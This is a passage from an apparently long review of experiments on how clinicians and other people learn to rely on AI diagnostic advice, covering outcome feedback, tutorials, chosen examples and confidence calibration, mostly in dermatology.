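Groh and colleagues randomly assigned each reader to one of two models. One was a neural network that classified 47% of the images correctly. The other was the same network with 65% of its mistakes replaced by correct answers, which raised its accuracy to 84%. The researchers compared how often the two groups of readers added the model's suggestion to their list or made it their leading diagnosis on the 236 images where both models gave the same output.

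| Readers | With the 47% model | With the 84% model |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 40% | 47% |
| Primary care physicians | 54% | 61% |

Both groups of dermatologists saw these images with the same suggestions. The groups differed in the suggestions they had received for other images, and in how often feedback had shown those suggestions to be right. Nobody had told the dermatologists the model's accuracy at the start, so the 7-point differences suggest that they learned from experience how far to rely on it.

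The differences are small for a model that was nearly twice as accurate, but they probably understate what readers had learned by the end. Each rate averages a reader's later cases with early ones, when they had seen almost no feedback. If readers were learning, the two groups should have started with similar rates and diverged over time. The published rates do not show whether this happened, but somebody could check using the public data. For readers who continued past ten images, the bar chart may also have contributed to the differences by showing them the model's accuracy directly.

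The experiment also can't show how much of the difference came from the feedback, because every reader received it. A dermatologist may recognise a good suggestion without being told the answer. If the model proposes lichen planus and she then notices a violet colour she had overlooked, she has learned something about the model before the site confirms the diagnosis. A run of absurd suggestions would make her trust the model less. Separating the effect of the feedback from that of the suggestions would require a group that saw the same suggestions but never the correct diagnoses. Groh and colleagues had little reason to include one, since they used feedback partly to make the experiment enjoyable enough for physicians to finish.

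### How much can ten cases teach about a model?

Suppose that eight of a model's first ten suggestions turn out to be right. The likelihood ratio compares how probable this record would be if the model's true accuracy were p₁ with how probable it would be if it were p₂:

likelihood ratio = (p₁ ÷ p₂)⁸ × ((1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₂))²

If a model gets eight of ten cases right, the likelihood ratio for accuracies of 84% and 47% is 1.787⁸ × 0.302², or about 9.5. A reader who had considered the two models equally likely should now be about 90% sure of having the better one. For accuracies of 90% and 80%, the ratio is 1.125⁸ × 0.5², or 0.64, so the same record slightly favours the worse model.

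| Accuracies compared | Eight right out of ten | Ten right out of ten | Average number of cases to reach 10 to 1, if the better model is in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% and 47% | 9.5 to 1 | 333 to 1 | About 8 |
| 90% and 80% | 0.64 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 | About 63 |

A clinic can therefore spot a very poor model after ten cases, but it can't tell which of two decent products is better, even if one makes twice as many mistakes as the other.

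How far a reader's estimate should move also depends on what they believed beforehand. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, use a formula that treats the starting estimate as if it came from S earlier cases:

new estimate = (S × starting estimate + right suggestions) ÷ (S + all suggestions)

With S = 10, a reader who starts by expecting 70% accuracy should expect 75% if eight of the first ten suggestions are right, and 60% if five are. These expectations differ by 15 points after ten cases, and by less before that, which makes the modest differences in Groh and colleagues' experiment less surprising.

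The website also hid some of the evidence about the model's accuracy. When a reader's own list already contained the model's suggestion, the site skipped the advice page and went straight to the correct diagnosis. Suppose a dermatologist lists the right diagnosis in 38% of cases, whether or not the model gets it right, and never lists one of the model's wrong suggestions. In 100 cases with the 84% model, she will already have listed 32 of its 84 right suggestions. The advice pages will show her the other 52 and all 16 wrong ones, so the model will appear right 76% of the time. The 47% model will appear right only 35% of the time. Unless she realised that a missing page meant agreement and allowed for it, the model would look less accurate the better she was at diagnosis.

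For both models, the accuracy of the suggestions shown on screen was probably also lower than the official figure. When a model classified an image as "other", the site suggested one of 36 less common diseases at random, which would usually be wrong even if "other" was correct.

Even without these complications, a reader can learn very little from ten cases about which suggestions to doubt. With eight main diseases, a reader would see each about once. Someone who saw the model miss one case of syphilis could not tell whether it was generally bad at diagnosing syphilis or the photograph was difficult.

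### Learning from outcomes outside dermatology

Outside dermatology, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of feedback in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* They asked psychology students 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then gave them AI advice on five of those questions. In the third of four experiments, with 420 students, the AI was either right on all of the first four questions or wrong on all four. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer, in which students had an average confidence of about 95%. The researchers randomly assigned whether students saw the correct answer after each question, and whether they had a conversation with the AI or received a one-line hint. The table shows how often students gave up their correct answer on the fifth question.

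| Form of advice and AI's earlier record | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, right four times | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation, wrong four times | 21% | 48% |
| One-line hint, right four times | 25% | 19% |
| One-line hint, wrong four times | 6% | 16% |

Students became warier of an AI that had been wrong four times in a row only if they received feedback. Those who did were much less likely to follow it than to follow one that had been right. This is stronger evidence than Groh and colleagues' experiment provides, because students were randomly assigned to receive feedback or not.

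However, feedback made students more likely to follow an AI with a good record when it was wrong. In conversations, 67% of students who had seen the AI proved right four times then gave up a correct answer, compared with 38% of those who had received equally good advice without feedback. The students given feedback had learned how reliable the AI was in general, and this misled them on the one question it got wrong. Outcome feedback on a good diagnostic model could likewise raise RAIR and lower RSR. That may be worthwhile if the model is usually right, but it doesn't mean readers have learned to spot its mistakes.

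Physicians may respond less strongly to feedback than these students did. The AI in this experiment was either always right or always wrong, which made its reliability unusually easy to learn, and the students had little expertise with which to judge its claims. In an earlier experiment without feedback, Jones and colleagues found that students resisted false claims more than true ones in their first conversation, which was about a question they felt sure of. The AI persuaded 54% of them when it was wrong and 88% when it was right. Dermatologists know far more about rashes than these students knew about physics, so they may be better at judging a model without seeing the answers.

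Biswas and colleagues studied how people's stated opinion of an AI changes from case to case. They reanalysed data from 240 people who did ten tasks each in grammar, travel planning and answering questions about pictures. After every task, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. Their estimate did not change in 67.3% of cases.

Participants who left their estimate unchanged didn't necessarily ignore the feedback. By the formula above, with S = 10, someone who expects 80% accuracy should move to only 82% after a right answer and drop to 73% after a wrong one. Many people wouldn't bother to move a slider 2 points. The data fit this pattern to some extent, since participants were more likely to change their estimate when the result was further from what they had expected. Researchers who ask readers to rate a model after every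 case should expect many identical ratings, even from readers who are learning.

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to use an AI's confidence scores to decide when to doubt it. Their 200 participants, recruited online, watched coloured dots move on a screen, saw which colour the AI had picked as more common, and judged whether it was right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so only the confidence score could help. Participants got feedback after each of 50 trials.

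| What the AI's confidence was like | Accuracy in trials 1–10 | Accuracy in trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when the AI was wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Participants learned to correct for an overconfident or underconfident AI, but 44% of those given a reversed confidence scale never learned to use it well. Most of the improvement came after the first ten trials, even though the task was easier than judging a real diagnostic model. The AI's confidence scores separated right from wrong answers so well that an ideal judge could have been correct 97% of the time.

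### When outcomes mislead

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, found that physicians can see many outcomes and still not realise that an AI is wrong. In their first experiment, 105 physicians each decided whether to give a new drug to 60 imaginary patients with a made-up disease, and after each decision they saw whether the patient recovered. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

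The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer was 50 for both. By treating more of the first group, they had helped to hide the error. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the first group would recover and 48% of the second, even though the drug was equally effective in both. To discover that the labels were wrong, the physicians had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other, or untreated with untreated.

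This can't be the whole explanation. In a second experiment with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so treating one group more often made no difference to its recovery rate. The physicians still rated the useless drug at 68 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47 for the others. They had no prior knowledge of the disease, and may reasonably have assumed that somebody had tested the AI. A dermatologist looking at a familiar rash is better able to doubt an AI's suggestion.

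Dermatologists in ordinary practice usually get a pathologist's answer only for the lesions they biopsy. A model that classifies some melanomas as benign may lead dermatologists to skip the biopsies that would reveal its mistakes, which would make it look more accurate than it is. The readers in Groh and colleagues' experiment saw the correct diagnosis whatever they had decided, so their feedback did not have this bias.

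### Learning to recognise skin disease

Feedback can also teach readers dermatology, but this takes many more cases. In *Improving Skin Cancer Diagnostics Through a Mobile App*, Nervil, Ternov and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned Danish primary care physicians to a quiz app or to no training. The physicians with the app had eight days to diagnose 500 lesions, each with a clinical photograph and a dermoscopic image. The app immediately showed whether each answer was right, gave the correct diagnosis and offered a short lesson on it. The physicians averaged about two and a half hours on the quizzes and 41 minutes reading.

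Eight days after the training ended, the 82 trained physicians who took the final test scored 66.4%, up from 52.0% before training. The 33 in the control group did not improve. The exact gain is uncertain because the test had only 12 questions and 14 of the 96 physicians assigned to the app did not take the final test. The control group received neither cases nor lessons, so the trial supports the training as a whole but does not show how much the feedback contributed.

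The share of correct diagnoses rose from 42.5% in the first 50 of the 500 quiz cases to 53.0% in the last 50, an average gain of less than a quarter of a percentage point per ten cases. Learning may be faster at the start, but Groh and colleagues' readers probably learned little dermatology from ten images. Both of their groups also received the same kind of feedback about the diseases, so knowledge of dermatology can't easily explain why one group accepted more suggestions.

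Those readers could more easily have learned which diseases the website showed unusually often. Pityriasis rubra pilaris, a rare scaly rash, appeared in 47 of the 364 images, or 13%, although only about 0.02% of people have it. A reader who saw it named twice in ten cases would have good reason to list it more often on the website, but doing the same in the clinic would be a mistake.

Complete beginners can improve quickly with enough practice. Jacoby and Kellman (2026), in *Categorization-driven perceptual learning changes perceived similarity*, showed psychology students two skin lesions at a time and asked which one was, for example, a nodular melanoma. After each answer, the students saw the correct name of both lesions. Over 500 trials in two sessions, their accuracy on new images rose from 17% to 73%, with ten diagnoses to choose from. These figures overstate the improvement because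 they cover only 31 of the 49 students recruited. The researchers excluded 15 for failing attention checks and three for improving too little. The study also had no untrained group for comparison.

In *The easy-to-hard training advantage with real-world medical images*, Roads, Xu and colleagues (2018) gave 62 students 384 trials of distinguishing melanomas from benign lesions, with feedback after each. The students got better at telling them apart in images they had not practised with, but lost part of the gain within two weeks. Half started with easy images and half with hard ones, but the order made no overall difference to how much they improved.

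Better recognition ought to help readers notice when a model is wrong, but none of these three studies included AI advice. Their participants also did roughly 40 to 50 times as many cases as the readers in Groh and colleagues' main analysis.

### Learning about oneself

Training usually makes physicians more confident as well as more accurate. In Nervil and colleagues' trial, average confidence rose from 1.6 to 2.1 on a four-point scale in the trained group and did not rise in the control group. In a pilot of the *Melanoma toolkit for early detection for primary care providers*, a training course that 40 people completed, participants classified 82.9% of lesions correctly before the course and 89.0% after it. The share who felt confident about identifying melanoma rose from 23.3% to 67.4%. The pilot's two increases are not directly comparable, since the first is in a percentage of lesions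 and the second in a percentage of people. Neither study shows whether the extra confidence was justified.

Feedback after each case should help readers judge this for themselves, because it shows them the correct answer beside each one they felt sure of. But ten images are too few to measure a person's ability well. A dermatologist who would list the right diagnosis 38% of the time in the long run could easily do so on one to six of the nine images other than the acne one. With six right, they would seem far better than the average specialist on Groh and colleagues' bar chart, and with one right, they would seem worse than the average generalist.

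## Do tutorials and chosen examples improve reliance?

People who see a model's mistakes at random need many cases to learn where it is weak. A tutorial could save them time by describing those weaknesses or using practice cases chosen to reveal them. In experiments with crowdworkers, chosen examples have sometimes improved decisions. In a large experiment with skin images, a few examples in the introduction made little difference to how much people trusted the model.

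### What do clinicians ask to know?

Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Hello AI*, interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for each prediction, the pathologists wanted to know the model's strengths and limitations, what its developers had designed it to do best, and its general tendencies, such as whether it graded cancers severely or leniently. They compared this to what they know about colleagues they ask for a second opinion. Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024), in *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI*, interviewed 12 health professionals and four students, who asked for benchmarks, practical benefits and a chance to try the system, as well as performance figures.

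*Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes a tutorial that the team behind the pathologist interviews wrote next. The team found that standard performance figures were of little use to pathologists, who didn't know how their own accuracy compared with the model's on the same kinds of case. When the team made that comparison, they found that the model was especially good at distinguishing grade group 1, the mildest cancers, from grade group 2. The tutorial therefore advised pathologists who were unsure between the two groups to consider an AI suggestion of group 1 carefully, because they might otherwise grade the cancer too high.

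This advice starts from the pathologist's own first impression, and a dermatology tutorial could do the same. In Lynch's test, GPT-6 Astra often misclassified melanomas as basal cell carcinomas. A tutorial for that model could tell readers who suspect melanoma not to rule it out just because the model classifies the lesion as basal cell carcinoma.

The team couldn't immediately answer some of the pathologists' questions, such as how well the model worked on crushed tissue. Nobody had labelled which samples were crushed, so the team couldn't calculate the model's accuracy on them. It later added these labels, mainly to improve the model. A dermatology team would need similar labels to measure a model's accuracy on skin with scabs or tattoos.

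Twenty pathologists read the tutorial as slides, then received a short summary in each of the eight weeks they spent grading biopsies. Of the seventeen who completed a survey at the end, nine mentioned the advice about groups 1 and 2.

| Pathologists | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nine who recalled the advice | 71% | 78% |
| Eight who did not | 69% | 72% |

The two groups were about equally accurate without AI, so the difference with AI is unlikely to come from general skill alone. But the pathologists who remembered the advice may have paid more attention to the AI. The team also thought of the comparison only after the study. Everyone received the tutorial, so the study had no untrained group. One pathologist said it was hard to absorb the material without seeing the tool in use, which is a reason to add practice trials.

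### Choosing examples that teach when to defer

In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) developed a way to choose practice trials. They treat a person's view of an AI as a rule for deciding which cases to hand over to it. The rule combines an existing habit, such as handing over a case whenever the person feels unsure, with lessons attached to examples the person has seen. When a new case closely resembles one of these examples, the person applies its lesson. If it resembles several, the person takes a vote among their lessons, with closer examples counting for more. If it resembles none, the person falls back on habit.

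Each example therefore stands for a region of similar cases. A small region teaches little, while a large one may include cases where the lesson is wrong. An algorithm chooses the examples and the size of their regions from past cases where the researchers know how often the person and the AI make mistakes:

1. Work out how many mistakes the person would make by following habit alone.
2. Try every possible example and region, and add the one that would prevent the most mistakes.
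3. Repeat, counting only the mistakes that remain, until there are enough examples.

This is a greedy method, meaning that it takes the best next step without planning ahead. It can miss the best possible set of examples, but Mozannar and colleagues prove a limit on how much it can lose:

mistakes prevented by the greedy set ≥ (1 − 1/e) × mistakes prevented by the best set

Here e is about 2.718, so the greedy set prevents at least 63% as many mistakes as the best set of the same size. The proof requires every case in a region to have the same best choice (keep or hand over). It also assumes that people learn exactly as the model describes and that the lessons don't change their skill at the task. The last assumption suits experts better than beginners, who may learn some dermatology from the examples.

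The person first answers each example, with the option of using the AI. They then see the correct answer, the AI's answer and whether handing the case to the AI was the better choice. Next they see two cases that mark the edge of the region, one just inside it and one just outside, where the best choice is the opposite. Finally, they write the lesson in their own words.

### An invented example with skin lesions

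Suppose researchers have 100 past lesions with known diagnoses, which fall into four groups. The numbers are invented. Within each group, all lesions are equally difficult for the dermatologist, and all are equally difficult for the model.

| Group | Lesions | Dermatologist wrong | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat brown patches on the face | 20 | 8 | 3 |
| Lesions on palms and soles | 20 | 3 | 9 |
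| Scabbed lesions | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| All others | 50 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 24 |

A dermatologist who always keeps her own answer makes 20 mistakes. The algorithm picks a brown patch on the face as the first example because following the model on such patches would cut her mistakes there from 8 to 3, and her total to 15. A lesson on ignoring the model for palms and soles would change nothing, since she already ignores it there.

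A colleague who always copies the model makes 24 mistakes. His first lesson teaches him to keep his own answer on palms and soles, which reduces his mistakes to 18. His second teaches him to do the same with scabbed lesions, which reduces them to 15. He needs no lesson about faces because he already follows the model there.

In the first dermatologist's tutorial, she might see a patch on a cheek and call it a harmless age spot. She then learns that it was an early melanoma and that the model recognised it. A patch on the temple and a similar one on the neck show her that the lesson applies to the face but not the neck. She writes herself a rule to go with the model on flat brown patches on the face.

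The algorithm needs data on where people make mistakes. In simulations with 30 teaching examples, Mozannar and colleagues measured how far people's accuracy would fall short of always choosing the better of their own answer and the AI's. The shortfall was 6.4 percentage points when the algorithm had full information and 6.9 when it had no data on people's habits. Without data on their mistakes, it was 13.5, not much better than the 16.7 without any teaching. Data on habits probably mattered little because a set of 30 examples can include some that a particular person doesn't need. To use the method, a clinic would need records of its clinicians' mistakes on different kinds of lesion.

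### Did real people learn the lessons?

Simulated learners who applied every lesson perfectly needed only four examples to raise their accuracy in an image-sorting task from 91.0% to 96.3%. People found it harder to apply the lessons. Mozannar and colleagues recruited 150 crowdworkers to answer questions about Wikipedia passages with help from a simulated AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. Fifty did nine examples chosen by the researchers' algorithm; 50 studied 18 examples chosen by LIME, an older method that highlights the words behind an AI's answer; and 50 had no teaching.

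All three groups then answered 15 questions without feedback. The AI was right on seven of them. The table shows each group's average score out of 100, based on how closely the words of each answer matched the correct answer.

| Group | All questions | Questions they answered themselves | Questions they handed to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples chosen by the algorithm | 58.2 | 67.6 | 50.7 |
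| Examples chosen by LIME | 52.9 | 56.9 | 48.1 |
| No teaching | 57.6 | 57.6 | 57.8 |

The first group did no better overall than the untaught group, but the comparison was uneven. Untaught workers could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, while taught workers had to decide without seeing it. Mozannar and colleagues hid the answer so that taught workers would have to rely on their lessons, but clinicians normally see the advice and can judge whether it is plausible.

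The last column shows that the lessons did little to help workers decide which questions to hand over to the AI. The AI scored 46.7 on the whole test, so workers who handed over questions at random would have scored about the same on those questions. Workers taught with the algorithm's examples scored only 4 points higher on the questions they handed over, and did better on the ones they kept.

Half of them (25 out of 50) correctly wrote down which topics the AI was good or bad at, compared with 14 out of 50 in the LIME group. These 25 scored 62.8 on the test, and the other 25 scored 53.5. The lessons may have caused this difference, but people who can spot such a pattern are probably also better at answering questions about a passage. Even those who spotted it scored only 53.4 on the questions they handed over to the AI, so they often didn't follow their own rules.

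### Stating the lesson in plain language

Because so many people failed to work out the lesson, the next version of the method gave it to them in writing. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023), a language model describes each region. The software then looks for cases that don't fit the description, and the language model revises it. For one set of road photographs, the first draft mentioned a highway at night but not that the road was empty. After comparison with photographs of busy streets, the description became "uncongested highway during the night".

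Crowdworkers used the method to decide whether blurred road photographs contained a traffic light and, in a second task, to answer multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022. Taught workers practised on examples with feedback and read a description of each region, including how accurate the AI and people were there. They then repeated the examples they got wrong. During the test, some workers also saw recommendations on whether to use the AI's answer.

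| Condition | Accuracy on traffic lights | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People with AI, untaught | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, taught | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI, untaught, with recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI, taught, with recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

Teaching raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points, a statistically significant gain, but made no difference to accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons. GPT-3.5 was so much better than people at the questions that they had less to gain from choosing when to use it, and its explanations often indicated when an answer was uncertain. On traffic lights, people and the AI were about equally accurate, so people had more to gain from knowing which cases each handled better.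 If the same holds in dermatology, such lessons might be most useful to experienced dermatologists, whose accuracy in Anriot and colleagues' study was close to that of the best model.

Workers who had no lessons had still read a summary of the AI. In the traffic-light task, the summary gave the AI's accuracy for several kinds of photograph, including 90% for those with more than five traffic lights and 62% for those with one to four. The 5.4 points are therefore what the lessons added to a fairly detailed written introduction.

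It is less clear that the descriptions were responsible for the benefit. Another group practised with feedback on examples from a different algorithm, without any descriptions, and reached 80.4%. This was not significantly better than the untaught group, which Mozannar and colleagues take as a sign that familiarity with the task can't explain the whole benefit. But the two taught groups had only about 50 people each, and the 2.2-point gap between them could be due to chance, so practice and feedback may explain much of the benefit.

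Taught workers pressed the button to use the AI's answer on 25.5% of the photographs, compared with 16.5% for untaught workers. The published results do not separate correct AI advice from incorrect advice, so they give neither a RAIR nor an RSR. The taught workers may have become better at choosing when to use the AI, or they may only have used it more.

### Five ways to introduce a skin-lesion model

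Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested much shorter introductions on skin images. In October 2025 they recruited 418 adults in the UK, in a sample designed to represent the population. All the participants learned the ABCDE rule for recognising melanoma (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving), the model's overall accuracy and how to interpret its output. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of five introductions:

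- no examples
- two examples where the model was confident
- two examples where it was unconfident
- one example of each kind
- one example of each kind, plus a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening an image slightly could greatly change the model's output, although the lesion was the same

Each participant then saw 15 dermoscopic images, one at a time. Each image came with a melanoma score from 0 to 100, a reliability score for how closely the image resembled the model's training data, and a map of the areas that had most influenced the model. The two scores sometimes differed widely, as with one lesion that scored 98 for melanoma but only 11 for reliability.

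For every image, participants used sliders to rate how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was. They also completed a 30-item questionnaire about trust in the system before and after the task. The 10% of participants who best estimated the model's accuracy earned a £1.50 bonus, but no participants were told the correct diagnoses.

| Introduction | Average trust in the predictions, out of 100 |
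|---|---|
| No examples | 67 |
| Confident examples | 70 |
| Unconfident examples | 71 |
| One of each | 71 |
| One of each, plus the demonstration | 73 |

These figures combine the ratings of trust and trustworthiness, which were almost identical. Only the difference between the first and last groups is statistically significant. Confident and unconfident examples had nearly the same effect, which is somewhat reassuring for researchers who worry that favourable examples will bias readers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, by Dratsch and colleagues, can't show whether such examples bias radiologists, because all the radiologists in its experiment started with ten correct ratings.

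However, the "unconfident" examples showed scores near the middle of the scale, not mistakes by the model. Someone who sees a model classify a melanoma as harmless with high confidence may react more strongly than someone who sees a middling score. The groups also differed less than it appears, because all participants could browse sample predictions before the task to get used to the screen. They typically switched between predictions 13 times, so even most of the "no examples" group probably saw several.

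### Did disclosing limitations help?

Surprisingly, the people who saw how easily the model's output could change trusted it more than those who saw no examples, and thought it was about 6 points more accurate. They had evidently understood the demonstration, because they scored higher than the other groups on questions that tested their understanding of it. Perhaps openness about a weakness made the developers seem more trustworthy, or the extra detail made the model seem more thoroughly tested. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

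Higher trust is an improvement only if people trusted the model too little before. Ventura and colleagues therefore measured how far each person's ratings were from six indicators of the model's performance, such as its accuracy on the 15 cases that person saw. After they allowed for differences such as people's general tendency to trust AI, the first and last groups still differed significantly on three of the six indicators for trust and four for estimated accuracy, but no longer on any for the questionnaire.

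In all five groups, including the one without examples, average trust did not differ significantly from the model's accuracy on the cases shown, which left little room for improvement. This measure compares averages, so it can't show whether people knew which predictions to doubt.

### How much did the cases matter?

Ventura and colleagues divided their images into five sets of 15 and showed each participant one set. The choice of set explained 6.4% of the variation in participants' trust ratings, and the introduction explained another 5.4%. The set explained 30.6% of the variation in the gap between those ratings and the model's performance, while the introduction explained only 3.2%. The researchers conclude that participants noticed how well the model did on the cases they saw, and that this influenced them more than the introduction did.

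The second comparison exaggerates the influence of the cases. Suppose everyone ignores the images and rates the model at 70, and the model is right on 60% of one set and 70% of another. The gap between rating and accuracy will be 10 points for everyone with the first set and zero for everyone with the second, so the set will explain all the variation in the gap even though the images affected nobody's rating. Something similar happened with the final questionnaire, where the set of images explained only 0.2% of the variation in people's scores but 12.4% of the variation in the gap. The trust ratings themselves are better evidence, and the cases affected them only slightly more than the introduction did.

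Calibration did not detectably improve over the 15 cases either. In one analysis, trust fell by about 0.2 points per case, but this trend was not significant after the researchers accounted for the introductions. Their statistical models of how calibration changed from case to case did not give reliable results. The study therefore found no sign of learning, but it is not strong evidence that learning is impossible. Its participants had little to learn from because they never saw the correct diagnosis, whereas Groh and colleagues' readers saw it after every case.

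### Would clinicians respond in the same way?

The participants in Ventura and colleagues' experiment had a short lesson on melanoma and did not diagnose the lesions themselves. A dermatologist can spot some of a model's mistakes without being told the diagnosis, so she could learn far more from the same two examples than the participants did. She may also know why blurring or poor lighting matters, and take a better photograph.

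On the other hand, dermatologists often stick to their first answer, and a short introduction may do little to change that. The experiment can't show whether an introduction would help, because it measured trust and not reliance. Participants gave no first answer that they could then keep or change, so RAIR and RSR couldn't be calculated. Someone may rate their trust in a model at 73 out of 100 and still overrule it whenever they disagree. The study is a good reason not to assume that a couple of examples will make readers better calibrated, but it doesn't show that a tutorial for dermatologists would fail.

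Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) ran a more direct test with radiologists in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*. They randomly assigned participants to watch a video about the potential of medical AI, its pitfalls, or both, or to watch no video. The radiologists then graded 15 pairs of mammograms on a five-point scale of suspicion, with a suggestion for each breast that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had made 8 of the 30 suggestions wrong.

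The videos had only a limited effect, and radiologists tended to follow both right and wrong suggestions whichever video they had seen. This pilot study split 92 radiologists across two experiments, so each group was small and a moderate benefit could have gone undetected. Unlike the pathologists' tutorial, the videos were about medical AI in general and did not explain when this particular AI was likely to be wrong. Six of the eight wrong suggestions were off by only one grade, and a warning that AI makes mistakes doesn't help a radiologist tell whether a suggested grade of 3 should have been a 2 or a 4.

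## Can practice make a reader's confidence match their accuracy?

Groh and colleagues' readers saw ten correct diagnoses and Ventura and colleagues' participants saw none, so neither group had much chance to learn how confident to be. Psychologists have tried much longer training and mostly found that showing people the right answer after each case does little to improve their calibration. Telling people how well their confidence has matched their accuracy over many cases works better. In a 2026 experiment, practice with an AI whose stated confidence was lower than its accuracy also worked better.

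No experiments appear to have tried to improve dermatologists' calibration in these ways. Two of the experiments below used medical images (chest X-rays and blood cells), but their readers were medical students and adults recruited online. One tested physicians on written cases. The others used tasks such as dating works of art or guessing people's incomes.

### What one right or wrong answer can show

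Suppose a dermatologist is 80% sure that a lesion is a naevus, and the pathologist finds a melanoma. Her confidence may still have been right, because a well-calibrated reader is wrong about one in five of the lesions she rates at 80%. She can learn little about her calibration from a single diagnosis, whether it is correct or not.

To check her calibration, a reader would have to look back at many of the answers she rated 80% likely to be correct. A well-calibrated reader is right on 80% of these answers, while an overconfident one might be right on only 60%. One correct answer is 1.3 times as likely to come from the well-calibrated reader (0.8 ÷ 0.6), and one wrong answer is twice as likely to come from the overconfident one (0.4 ÷ 0.2). If the reader is overconfident, it takes an average of about 22 such answers for the evidence of this to reach 10 to 1. A reader who uses the whole scale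 needs several times as many answers. But a single mistake is enough to show that a rating of 100% was too high.

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (Hegeman, Hasan et al., 2026) notes that trainers often need 100 or more answers to estimate one person's miscalibration. It also cites experiments by Baranski and Petrusic (1994) and Martin and Mandel (2025) as evidence that neither outcome feedback nor a scoring rule that rewards honest confidence ratings improves calibration.

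### Feedback on many answers at once

Performance feedback shows readers how closely their past confidence matched their accuracy. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), participants made 200 probability assessments in each of 11 sessions. After each session, they saw a graph of their calibration and discussed it with the researchers for five to ten minutes. They became much better calibrated, and almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A three-session version gave the same pattern. The skill carried over only modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others, so a dermatologist who became well calibrated on one kind of lesion might not be well calibrated on another.

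The type of feedback matters too. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal asked people to make 55 forecasts of football games in each of four sessions. Feedback about calibration improved their calibration. Feedback about discrimination did not improve their forecasts, presumably because knowing that your forecasts fail to separate winners from losers doesn't help you predict who will win.

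Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, compared performance feedback with lessons on the subject. They showed 84 psychology students 100 slides of artworks and asked how likely each work was to come from the later of two periods. Half the slides were hard and half easy. One group then got a personal calibration graph and two to five minutes of advice, mainly about avoiding extreme probabilities. Another group heard a 30-minute art history lecture and practised on 20 slides. The rest did an unrelated task. All the students then judged 100 new slides.

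| Training | Slides | Accuracy before and after | Overconfidence before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance feedback | Hard | 56% → 58% | 19 → 11 points |
| Performance feedback | Easy | 73% → 75% | 4 → −2 points |
| Art lecture | Hard | 57% → 71% | 18 → 18 points |
| Art lecture | Easy | 74% → 81% | 4 → 11 points |
| None | Hard | 58% → 60% | 19 → 17 points |
| None | Easy | 75% → 79% | 5 → 2 points |

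Performance feedback made students less overconfident without making them more accurate. They seem to have become less confident in general, since they also ended up slightly underconfident on the easy slides. The benefit is less certain for calibration error, a broader measure, which fell significantly on the hard slides in the feedback group but not significantly more than in the untrained group.

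The art history lecture made students more accurate but did not reduce their overconfidence. Their confidence rose by about 15 points on both the hard and easy slides, while their accuracy rose by 14 points on the hard slides and only 7 on the easy ones.

A dermoscopy course could have a similar effect. In *Skin Cancer and Dermoscopy Training for Primary Care Physicians*, the share of participants reporting high or extremely high confidence with dermoscopic images rose from 31% to 59% after the course. More confident diagnoses were more likely to be correct, with each extra point on the five-point scale multiplying the odds by 1.34. At that rate, physicians who were right half the time at the lowest rating would be right about 76% of the time at the highest. But the ratings weren't percentages that could be compared directly with accuracy, so they can't show whether the additional confidence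 was justified.

### Do clinicians become better calibrated when they see the diagnosis?

In *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* (2021), Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues gave 69 first-year general-practice residents 12 written cases, including one of rosacea and one of scarlet fever. The residents diagnosed each case and rated their confidence from 1 to 9. A randomly chosen half then saw the correct diagnosis next to their own.

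The feedback did not significantly change how well residents' confidence matched their accuracy. Residents were right on a little over 40% of cases with or without it, and on average they were overconfident.

| Average confidence, 1 to 9 | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 6.49 | 5.90 |
| Incorrect diagnoses | 5.30 | 5.11 |

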